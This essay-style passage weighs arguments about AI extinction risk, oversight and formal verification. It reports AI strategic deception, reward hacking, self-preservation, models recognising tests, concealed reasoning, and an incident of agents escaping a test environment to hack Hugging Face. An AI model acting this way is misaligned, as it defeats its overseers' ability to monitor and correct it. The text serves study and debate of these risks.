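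A good record on other questions might be a reason to trust somebody's hunch. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that it cannot show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. In their example, two forecasters answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below a floor ε, set at 1 per cent. Only a fraction ε of the questions fall below the floor. On those, under a common scoring rule based on logarithms, the second forecaster does worse by an amount proportional to ε, so the average gap over all questions is about ε². Chance variation in an average over N questions shrinks as 1/√N, so the gap becomes visible only when

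1/√N < ε², or N > 1/ε⁴ = 10⁸.

It would take about a hundred million questions to tell which forecaster is better.

That number is so large mainly because the forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the chance variation cancels, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough. If every question concerns a one-in-a-million event, a few hundred are enough, because a forecaster who gives each event a 1 per cent chance expects several to happen, and almost certainly none will. A track record could therefore reveal exaggeration in principle, but nobody has hundreds of settled questions that resemble AI extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no track record can show that these estimates are reliable.

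They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and because the logarithmic scoring rule gives forecasters an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens. They set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk because they think the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions. They conclude that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible and should not restrict AI development.

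A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities let the public see who has been right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones such as test results or economic effects, so the disagreement is mostly about extinction. A bigger problem, which a reader of their essay pointed out, is that they say restrictions are "likely to increase x-risk" (the risk of extinction), and it is hard to see how they can know this if nobody can estimate that risk.

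### Claims that nobody can test

The investor Marc Andreessen calls claims of AI catastrophe unfalsifiable, meaning no observation could show them to be wrong. This is partly true of the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone. A year without disaster doesn't rule out one the next year, and if the prediction came true, nobody would be left to confirm it. But people can test claims about the steps that lead there, such as whether capable systems deceive their users or break out of the environments meant to confine them.

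In the classic argument for AI catastrophe, AI improves itself faster and faster, becomes superintelligent and turns out to have lethal goals. As of November 2025, El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, found no instance of sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or misalignment that engineers could not fix. He argued that sixty years without any of them should make people more sceptical.

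How much more sceptical depends on how surprising the absence would be if the danger were real. By Bayes' rule, the odds of real danger should change by the factor

P(no signs | danger) / P(no signs | no danger).

If the danger is real, there may have been only a 1-in-5 chance of seeing no signs of it by 2025. If seeing no signs was certain without the danger, then their absence cuts the odds that the danger is real by a factor of five. But if signs would appear only in systems stronger than those of 2025, seeing none was almost certain whether or not the danger is real, and the odds hardly change. Most of the sixty years are weak evidence because there were no capable systems to observe. The blogger titotal makes a similar point in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. A trend based on the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction,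 but it would describe current technology, not the future systems people worry about.

El Louadi also thinks that talk of extinction distracts from surveillance and concentrated corporate power. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls it a story imposed by the AI industry. Ball's account might explain why the claims get so much attention, but it is not evidence that they are false. It also fits poorly with the fact that some people who make them criticise the industry. According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, a safety researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic in 2026 put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

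### From "we cannot know" to "it will be fine"

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, has debated many people who are not worried about AI catastrophe. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he writes that many of their arguments are really "intuitions of people who feel certain that there is no danger". He wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about, because the stakes are so high. He adds that nobody can demonstrate a satisfactory way to control even current systems.

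This is Rudner's principle, but on its own it would also apply to dropping a pencil, so Bengio's case needs a plausible mechanism. In the one he proposes, developers give an AI a goal and some safety rules written in ordinary language. Nothing goes wrong if the goal is easy to reach within the rules, but if it is hard, a capable system will tend to find actions that satisfy the letter of the rules but defeat their purpose, much as a company's lawyers find loopholes. Staying switched on and gaining more control help with almost any goal, so the system may pursue both even if nobody intended it to. Developers cannot easily check for this because they design how the system learns rather than writing its behaviour directly.

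That is enough to distinguish AI from pencils and dragons, but not to show how likely a catastrophe is. LeCun, for one, expects people to develop countermeasures as AI advances, as they have with earlier technologies.

Scott Alexander calls the inference from "we cannot know what will happen" to "it will be fine" the "safe uncertainty fallacy". The inference fails because ignorance supports a low probability no more than a high one. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid the fallacy, since they never say that the risk is small, but anyone who cites their essay as a reason to stop worrying commits it. Dismissing the danger requires a reliable low estimate, and even the median superforecaster's 0.38 per cent amounts to about 30 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. That forecast may be far too high, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but if such forecasts can't be trusted, they can't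 be used to show that the risk is below one in a million.

The opposite mistake is to treat not knowing whether a catastrophe will happen as a 50 per cent chance that it will. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at about 50 per cent. Irving was chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute and had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. He does not present the number as precise, but chose it to convey that several basic debates about AI are unresolved, and he expects them to stay that way until it is too late to change course. A news summary, *Media Monitor* (2026), lists the four skills he thinks an AI would need: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts from people, and planning and coordination among many agents. He considers these very close to what companies already train for.

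Unresolved debates do not necessarily produce a coin toss. Irving says that survival depends on what AI can do, what motivates it and how people act. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each of these is equally likely to go well or badly and that they are independent. If disaster requires all three to go badly, its probability is

(1/2)³ = 12.5 per cent,

but if any one of them is enough, it is

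1 − (1/2)³ = 87.5 per cent.

So the estimate depends on how the debates relate to each other as well as on how unsettled they are. Irving advises pausing AI development now, and this advice depends little on the exact figure, since few people would accept a 12.5 per cent chance of everyone dying. It depends more on his claim that the answers will come too late, because otherwise it might make sense to wait for them.

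### Science as a court

In *Science and speculation*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) is more hopeful about the timing. She is very worried about AI, but she defends the scientific habits that make it hard to establish that the worry is justified. She compares science to a court. Courts exclude rumours about where a defendant was and the impression that he looks shifty, although both may be good evidence. Science is similarly strict about what it admits, which makes it slower than an ideal reasoner and some far-sighted individuals. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, and Cotra thinks a scientific consensus took about eighty more years to form.

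Science can bring people to agree even when they start far apart. Suppose one person gives a claim odds of 1 to 10 and another gives it 1 to 100,000. Evidence that is ten times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false moves them to even odds and 1 to 10,000, so they still disagree. Evidence ten million times likelier moves them to a million to 1 and 100 to 1, and both now accept the claim. Cotra thinks science at its best collects evidence this strong. People will never agree on their starting odds, but they can agree about evidence strong enough to make those odds irrelevant. Rules such as peer review and announcing a study's methods in advance also mean that nobody has to rely on a scientist's personal honesty.

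Cotra has more sympathy for Narayanan and Kapoor than most people who share her fears, though she strongly disagrees with them about the danger. She expects that if governments could act on weaker evidence, they would ban vaccines more often than they would adopt sensible AI rules. The arguments about superintelligence are speculative, as Arrhenius's were, and she thinks society should treat speculation differently from established fact.

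Even so, she believes that for AI these norms have "a serious chance of getting us killed", because the technology changes faster than anyone can study it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which early-2025 AI tools made programmers slightly slower. When her colleagues tried to study late-2025 tools, the design no longer worked, because participants dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid doing their normal tasks without AI. Sceptical arguments become outdated just as quickly. In 2025 Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reported that language models showed "no signs" of the rapid improvement of 2022 and 2023, but by 2026 that was no longer a reason for doubt.

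Cotra still thinks scientists have a chance of reaching a strong enough consensus in time to justify serious technical standards, though she does not say how likely this is. Researchers now have real AI agents to test, and each new model leads more of them to take catastrophic risks seriously. The pace of AI development may even help, by forcing agreement faster than was possible for tobacco or climate change.

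Her comparison is weakest when the evidence is inconclusive. A criminal court then acquits, and society accepts that some guilty people will go free. AI companies carry on, and if that is a mistake, it could kill everyone. But courts use different standards for different decisions, and a judge needs less evidence to order a search than a jury needs to convict. Similarly, evidence too weak to justify banning a technology might still justify making companies test it.

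### Grading the plausibility of losing control

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, tried to set a standard between dismissal and proof. They define loss of control as when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, and they focus on systems that seek power. Loss of control might lead to extinction but is not the same thing. They graded the quality of the evidence but did not estimate a probability.

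They took 19 recent studies and eight properties that might make an AI hard to control. For each study and property, three of them separately rated whether the test measured the property, whether it covered all of the property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They settled differences by majority vote. If any rating was "insufficient", the evidence counted as speculative. If most were "caution", the property was rated weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on what the study found. If most were "reasonable", it was rated highly plausible or highly implausible. They then combined the studies of each property.

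| Property | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Several independent demonstrations, but under artificial prompting |
| Reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) | Weakly plausible | Two studies agree, but it rarely happened |
| Agency, persuasion, self-preservation, and pursuing the wrong goal in new settings | Weakly plausible | Few studies, narrow experiments, or both |
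| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Two studies point in opposite directions |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and where it is) | Weakly implausible | The best study is negative, and positive results may reflect memorisation |

Overall, the paper calls loss of control "weakly plausible", and stresses that this does not mean unlikely. No study it reviewed did well on whether its results would hold in the real world, and the systems the studies covered date from mid-2025 or earlier. Three of the paper's six writers, including the lead author, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme AI risks. The writers also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results. The modest verdict is more credible because both facts would tend to favour a stronger one.

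It is less clear how the eight verdicts combine. At one point, Uuk and colleagues call the properties necessary for loss of control. If all eight are necessary, the overall case can be no stronger than the case for the weakest, situational awareness. If they only contribute to loss of control, the strength of the overall case depends on how much each one matters, which the paper does not model.

A dangerous property may also remain "weakly plausible" on this scale until the danger arrives. For example, the best evidence that an AI can replicate itself would be an AI spreading copies across the internet against its developers' wishes, and no responsible researcher would arrange that. Uuk and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend investing in better tests rather than dismissing the risk or raising a short-term alarm.

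### Three routes to extinction

According to The Sociable, RAND's May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, examined three ways AI could kill everyone: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious geoengineering (deliberate harm to the climate). It found that AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own at present, but could still cause great devastation if somebody programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

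Michael Vermeer, who worked on the report, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seemed to him "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom". According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the report found that extinction is possible but extremely difficult to cause, and that pandemics are a more serious route to it than nuclear war or climate change. Vermeer favours stronger safety measures and opposes shutting down AI research.

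Killing everyone is much harder than killing most people, because some live in remote places or would survive by luck. A pandemic that killed nine people in ten would be a catastrophe but not extinction. RAND's finding is therefore a reason to lower estimates of the risk of extinction, but a much weaker reason to dismiss catastrophe. The finding also covers only the routes that somebody thought to include, as the ignition calculation did.

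Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that the difficulty of killing everyone matters little once people have lost control. An AI in charge could order some people to kill others, or get a few to build weapons under a false pretext. It would not need to hurry, since it could have billions of years to finish. This is a good answer to anyone who imagines a single attack that must succeed at once. But it assumes that an AI has already taken control for good, which Uuk and colleagues found only weakly plausible on the evidence so far.

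### What would change minds

Learning more about today's AI may not resolve much of the disagreement about extinction. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to break down arguments from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about extinction. The optimists and pessimists disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about current facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they differ over how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but their disagreements suggest looking for evidence on those two questions.

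Sceptics should worry more if AI systems begin to do what the argument for danger predicts. Scribner writes that before AI threatened humanity, it would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. AI systems have begun to show some of these abilities. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated, without authorisation, to break out of their test environment and hack Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

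The incident makes El Louadi's claim that such systems lack autonomous agency much harder to defend. It also supplies some of the real-world evidence that Uuk and colleagues could not find in laboratory studies. It is less clear how much the incident should raise estimates of the risk of extinction, since faulty isolation and a badly chosen goal could produce the same behaviour in a system that people could easily control. The agents also exchanged tens of thousands of messages describing their actions, which helped people work out what happened. That is reassuring only while AI systems keep revealing their plans, and Irving says that the latest models increasingly conceal their thoughts. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Scribner cites, found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control.

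Older reassurances about AI have failed. Cotra recalls debates about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without supervision, and people have now done all three. But she notes that a lot of speculative writing from ten or fifteen years ago imagined superintelligence arriving without warning, and that the world looks nothing like that. Gradual progress gives people more chances to notice and fix problems, which should make pessimists somewhat less worried.

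The mathematician Timothy Gowers has partly changed his mind. In January 2025 he argued to Yudkowsky that AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone, and that it was not clear it had any. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he describes those arguments as first thoughts to which the worried side had long had answers. He has joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he does not know how worried he ought to be. He gives no probability and did not need one to decide that the question deserved more work.

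Evidence could also reassure people who fear catastrophe. Bengio wants a technical method that demonstrably keeps advanced AI under control. The case for alarm would be much weaker if developers had such a method and it kept working on each more capable generation of models, including in tests by people trying to defeat it. Nobody had shown such a method by the autumn of 2026.

Whether people could recover is harder to settle by observation. People survived the Hugging Face attack and learned from it, as LeCun would expect. Containing a long series of failures would suggest that people can contain similar ones. But Yampolskiy argues that extinction allows no second chance, and a system capable of causing it would differ from all the systems in that series.

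## Whether AI safety calls for proof or for judgement

If people might not recover from an AI system's first serious failure, they need some assurance that it is safe before anyone releases it. Some researchers want a mathematical proof that the system will stay within set limits, and others want a calculated probability of disaster. AI companies mostly rely on their own experts' judgement, which they set out in published documents so that outsiders can criticise it.

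### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for proof. It argues that above some level of risk, developers should have to show that a system is safe, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants must, and that tests alone cannot show this. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also behave well only when it recognises a test.

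Even a test record with no failures is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to assume. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. But a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37 per cent chance of covering that distance without a failure, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of three failures per million miles.

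Their alternative has these parts:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and includes what the designers are unsure about.
- The *safety specification* defines, in the same mathematical terms, which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model. If it cannot, it may instead produce an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

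The proof-based approach doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI works inside. In one version, the AI proposes an action along with a proof that the action is safe, and a simple program called a gatekeeper checks the proof before allowing the action.

To see what such a proof covers, suppose a robot cart runs along a corridor towards a wall 10 metres from its starting point. In the world model, the command "go" moves the cart forward by at most 1 metre, and "stop" leaves it where it is. The specification requires the cart's distance from the start, x metres, to stay below 10. The control program sends "go" when x is 8 or less, and "stop" otherwise.

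The cart starts at 0 metres. Whenever its position is 8 metres or less, its next position is at most 9 metres, and above 8 metres it stays put. It can therefore never pass 9 metres. This is a complete proof, and a computer could check it instantly.

Now suppose somebody spills oil on the floor, and "go" sends the cart sliding 2.5 metres. It hits the wall if it starts from 8 metres. The proof contains no mistake, but the floor no longer matches the model. Or suppose a child sits down 5 metres along the corridor. The cart can hit the child and still meet its specification, which covers only the wall.

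Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the first kind of failure. Suppose that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and that a proof shows the system to be safe in the model for n steps. The system is then safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million and the system takes one step per second, the guaranteed probability of safety falls to 37 per cent after a million steps, or less than twelve days. The true probability may be much higher, since many errors in a model do no harm. But to guarantee a risk below one in a million over those twelve days, ε would have to be about 10⁻¹², and no proof can establish that it is. Ord and colleagues want people to count the chance that a safety argument is flawed, and ε is part of that chance.

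Dalrymple and colleagues also point to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. This is good evidence for the value of theory but weaker evidence for the value of proof, because engineers used well-tested theory and wide margins, and could learn from collapses, without proving that bridges would stand.

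### Objections and replies

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal has "just moved" the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly which threats they are worried about.

Nora Ammann, who helped to write the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be safe to use without being exact. It might give only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature, without predicting the actual value. The cart's designers could likewise assume that "go" moves it by up to 3 metres, and send the command only when x is 6 or less. The proof then holds even with the oil, but on a dry floor the cart never gets past 7 metres. Like the pessimistic premises of the ignition calculation, this assumption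 does not help with something nobody included, such as the child.

Ammann also suggests monitoring the system while it runs. If events depart from the model's predictions, a simpler and more cautious backup would take over. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but that it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That seems too harsh, since the guarantee holds only while the model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is. But a monitor helps only if the departure shows up before the harm is done.

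Another objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that an AI able to endanger humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This does not quite follow, because an attacker only needs a model good enough for one plan to succeed, while a verifier needs one that covers everything the system might do and that people can audit. Their stronger answer is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a real advantage, but it supports writing assumptions down more than it supports calling the result guaranteed.

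The dispute over DNA synthesis machines shows how much judgement can remain even with a proof. Critics doubted that anyone could prove such a machine safe, because nobody can reliably predict a new virus's effect on the human body from its genetic sequence. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, replied in a comment on Ammann's post that they had never suggested predicting this. A biosafety board could list permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else. This is far more feasible, but the board must still judge which sequences are safe, and the proof would only enforce its decision.

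Ammann's more ambitious idea is to model whether any protein in a virus could help it enter a human cell, and to refuse to make the sequence if so. She accepts that this would block some useful gene therapies and that it is too hard at present. It would also miss a virus that destroyed crops.

She does not think the approach suits chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify safety formally. It fits areas that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about these closed areas when asked whether proof is feasible, but about current and near-future AI in general when explaining why proof matters. Ammann's best answer is that provably secure infrastructure would be harder for a rogue AI, or a person using AI, to attack. That would be valuable but would not show that the AI itself is safe.

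Hatfield-Dodds also called the proposal "vaporware", meaning a product that is announced but never delivered. Another commenter on Ammann's post thought this unfair, because the paper was less than a year old and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and others were funding many projects that could test the idea. Ammann now directs ARIA's programme, which originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. In May 2026 Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for modelling and proof, and made cybersecurity its first application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight projects, sharing £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. These changes don't refute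 the original proposal, but they bring ARIA's work closer to what Hatfield-Dodds considered realistic.

### What cheaper proofs change

Until recently, one of the strongest objections to proof was that experts could spend years proving a modest program correct. AI has largely removed this obstacle. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by its models, many with code in the proof-checking language Lean. Anthropic has formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude also proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years.

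Proof works best for software. A model of a physical object, such as a floor, can be inaccurate, but compiled code is already a set of exact instructions, so a world model of it can be very accurate. The hardware may still fail, and somebody still has to specify what "secure" means.

A post on a mathematics blog, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), shows how easily a specification can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful but would reject any proof of it. Similarly, about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. The same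 collection also shows the value of checking. A sign error by OpenAI's models led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code.

Mathematicians have some protection that safety engineers lack. A mistake in stating a theorem often makes it false, and therefore impossible to prove. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, nobody is known to have carefully checked them all, and the best evidence that they are right is that the proof exists. A mistake in a safety specification can instead make the proof easier. For example, engineers who forget to mention children have to prove only that a cart will never hit a wall, which is easier than proving that it will never hit a wall or a child.

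Even short specifications are hard to get right. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a set of 161 programming problems with formal specifications. They found arguable errors in 80 of them, although the people who made the set had accepted each one. Some problems had two different specifications that were both defensible. A rule such as "do not harm people" is unlikely to be easier to specify than a small program.

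Ammann makes much the same point, writing that as proofs become easier, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Her programme therefore also funds tools that help people find gaps in specifications, and research into how the people affected can help decide what counts as acceptable.

Most of the public would have to take such proofs on trust. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a result because Lean has checked it is "basically an appeal to authority". It is better than most such appeals, since other people can repeat the check, though doing so may take unusual resources. The Xena post describes how its writer ran out of memory trying to check Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent him access to a machine with 96 processor cores.

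### The Compton constant

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal, asked AI companies to calculate the Compton constant, the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, before building one. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes him as saying that it is not enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". He hoped that if several companies used an agreed method, this would create political pressure for safety rules.

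According to the news report *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, Tegmark's own calculations gave a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The figure seems to rest on work with three of his students. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied whether a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one. They treated supervision as a contest and rated both sides with Elo scores, the system used in chess. A player rated d points below an opponent should win with probability

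1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

so someone 400 points behind should win about 9 per cent of the time.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" examines how well weaker AIs can supervise stronger ones. It measures how skill in four games depends on general ability. The games include a debate and a search for flaws that the stronger AI has hidden in computer code. From these measurements, the paper calculates that supervision across a large gap in ability would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in the best game and 9.4 per cent in the worst.

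These are success rates in games where the stronger AI is trying to win. To get from there to the chance of losing control, one also needs the chance that somebody builds an AI with such an advantage, that it works against its supervisors, and that people cannot recover when supervision fails. Suppose, as an illustration, that somebody certainly builds it and that each of the other two has a probability of one half. The result is

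0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 22 per cent.

An AI that could try repeatedly would raise the probability of catastrophe. The study helps with one factor, and the rest depend on judgement, as was the case when people first asked how likely the atmosphere was to ignite.

Still, 22 per cent would be a terrible risk, and so would 1 per cent. These calculations are much more useful for showing that a risk is too high than for showing that it is acceptably low. If supervisors won all of 1,000 independent games, the rule of three would still allow a failure rate of up to 0.3 per cent, and the real system might be stronger than any in the games. A company could not use these calculations to show that a risk was below Compton's three in a million.

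A calculated risk is also of no use without a limit to compare it with. Häggström discusses a suggestion by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who calls the highest acceptable probability of extinction from AI one's "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2 per cent, because he thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release carried a separate 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be

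0.98³⁵ ≈ 49 per cent.

### "Further research is needed"

Häggström thinks AI companies are already repeating the mistake he sees in the first atomic test. In 2023 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources without human help, and added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". He finds this eerily similar to the end of Konopinski, Marvin and Teller's report on atmospheric ignition, which also called for more work, and in both cases the people in charge went ahead anyway.

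The comparison fits OpenAI better than it fits the bomb. The ignition report came only after the test, but OpenAI published its caveat with the product. The physicists had also calculated a margin of safety, while OpenAI had no theory from which to calculate one. Because nitrogen does not change, the question stayed settled once physicists had measured how readily it fuses, whereas further research on GPT-4 could not settle the question for later models.

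On the other hand, people could give GPT-4 the relevant tasks and watch it fail, which was not possible with the atmosphere. Häggström doubts that such tests will keep working. No finite set of tests covers every situation, and users kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A model might also hide its abilities, so anyone who trusts the results must already assume that it cannot or will not deceive the testers, which he calls circular. This objection is serious for models capable of such deception, but much weaker for a model as limited as GPT-4.

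The objection has become more pressing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models distinguish tests from real use more often than before, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

### Safety cases

If neither proof nor a trustworthy probability is available, companies can at least set out their reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI safety cases usually argue that a model is unable to cause a given harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it.

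OpenAI's conclusion about GPT-4 was an argument from inability. A full safety case would break it into separate claims, which might be that the model cannot replicate itself because it failed certain tasks, that these tasks are easier than real replication, and that the testers got the best performance the model could give. A critic can then dispute the last claim alone. A safety case may include mathematical proofs, test results and expert opinion, so it still relies on judgement, but readers can see where.

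To argue that a risk is acceptable, a company must first decide how much risk it would accept, and few companies have done this clearly. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how they would measure them. Most scored near zero on looking for dangers nobody had yet identified. Many companies also write only that they "may consider" a major step such as pausing development.

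These scores need some care because they measure what companies promise in writing, which may be better or worse than what they do, and because a member of the same research organisation had co-written the framework behind the criteria. But the low marks cannot all be due to an impossible standard, because a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

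### Levels borrowed from biology

Anthropic based its policy on AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the four biosafety levels for laboratories. As Dalrymple and colleagues summarise the original version, level 1 is for systems that pose no meaningful catastrophic risk. Level 2 covers early signs of dangerous abilities, such as instructions for biological weapons too unreliable to be of much use. Level 3 covers systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or can act on their own to a limited extent. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined.

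The analogy holds in one useful way, because both schemes match precautions to the apparent danger, as the Asilomar agreement on recombinant DNA did. People can therefore do harmless work with little trouble, and they can act without knowing the exact probability of harm.

The comparison with biosafety levels fails because biologists usually know what they are handling. They learned how dangerous anthrax and smallpox are from outbreaks and infected laboratory workers. An AI company has to assign a level to a model that has existed for weeks, and the model, unlike a pathogen, may recognise the tests and behave better during them. Stelling and colleagues point out that older industries improved by learning from accidents, which is not an acceptable way to learn about catastrophes that might be irreversible.

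The purpose of containment also differs. A laboratory keeps its microbes inside, while an AI company usually sells access to its model, so its safeguards have to stop customers from misusing the model as well as thieves from copying it.

Engineered flu is a closer comparison to AI than anthrax is, since nobody had experience of an H5N1 virus that spread through the air. The comparison is discouraging, because experts disagreed by a factor of millions about the risk even though the flu laboratories had well-defined safety levels.

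### What companies have decided

Anthropic first applied its third safety level in May 2025, to the model Claude Opus 4. The *System Card* (2025) describes the tests the company ran under its policy before release. Anthropic had not established that the model could give serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, but it could not rule this out, so it added the stricter safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies made similar decisions that year because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make such weapons. A biological weapon might kill a large share of humanity, though most would kill far fewer people.

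This is a precautionary standard for the safeguards, because Anthropic would have needed evidence of safety to leave them out but could add them without proof of danger. The standard for the release was much weaker, because nobody had to show that the remaining risk was below a stated figure. Adamala and colleagues also said that they could not rule out a catastrophe from mirror bacteria, and they concluded that nobody should make the bacteria. "Cannot rule out" is therefore not enough by itself to decide what to do. The difference between the two decisions may be reasonable, since AI models have large benefits and the safeguards probably reduce the risk.

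Anthropic has also published reports on the risk of sabotage, meaning that its own models might secretly work against people in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. These reports are close to safety cases. In the first, published in 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not completely negligible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report and broadly agreed, but criticised parts of the reasoning. The burden was on Anthropic to make an argument strong enough to persuade informed outsiders.

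Outside review is worth most when the reviewer can disagree in public. In November 2026, METR reviewed the risk report that Anthropic had published that August, and said the company had understated how much AI was speeding up its progress. METR had seen internal data, and estimated in a separate assessment that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but the public has to trust METR's judgement instead of checking the argument itself.

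Days later, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The policy counts either an observed speed-up or an expected one, and the company said that its decision was "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. Anthropic treated the threshold as met without requiring evidence from current models, whereas the usual complaint is that companies wait for proof of danger. This put the burden of proof on anyone who thought that the acceleration would not come, which seems right for a technology that changes faster than people can study it. But outsiders find it harder to check a company's expectations than its test results, and another company with the same data could expect less progress and decide that it had not met the threshold.

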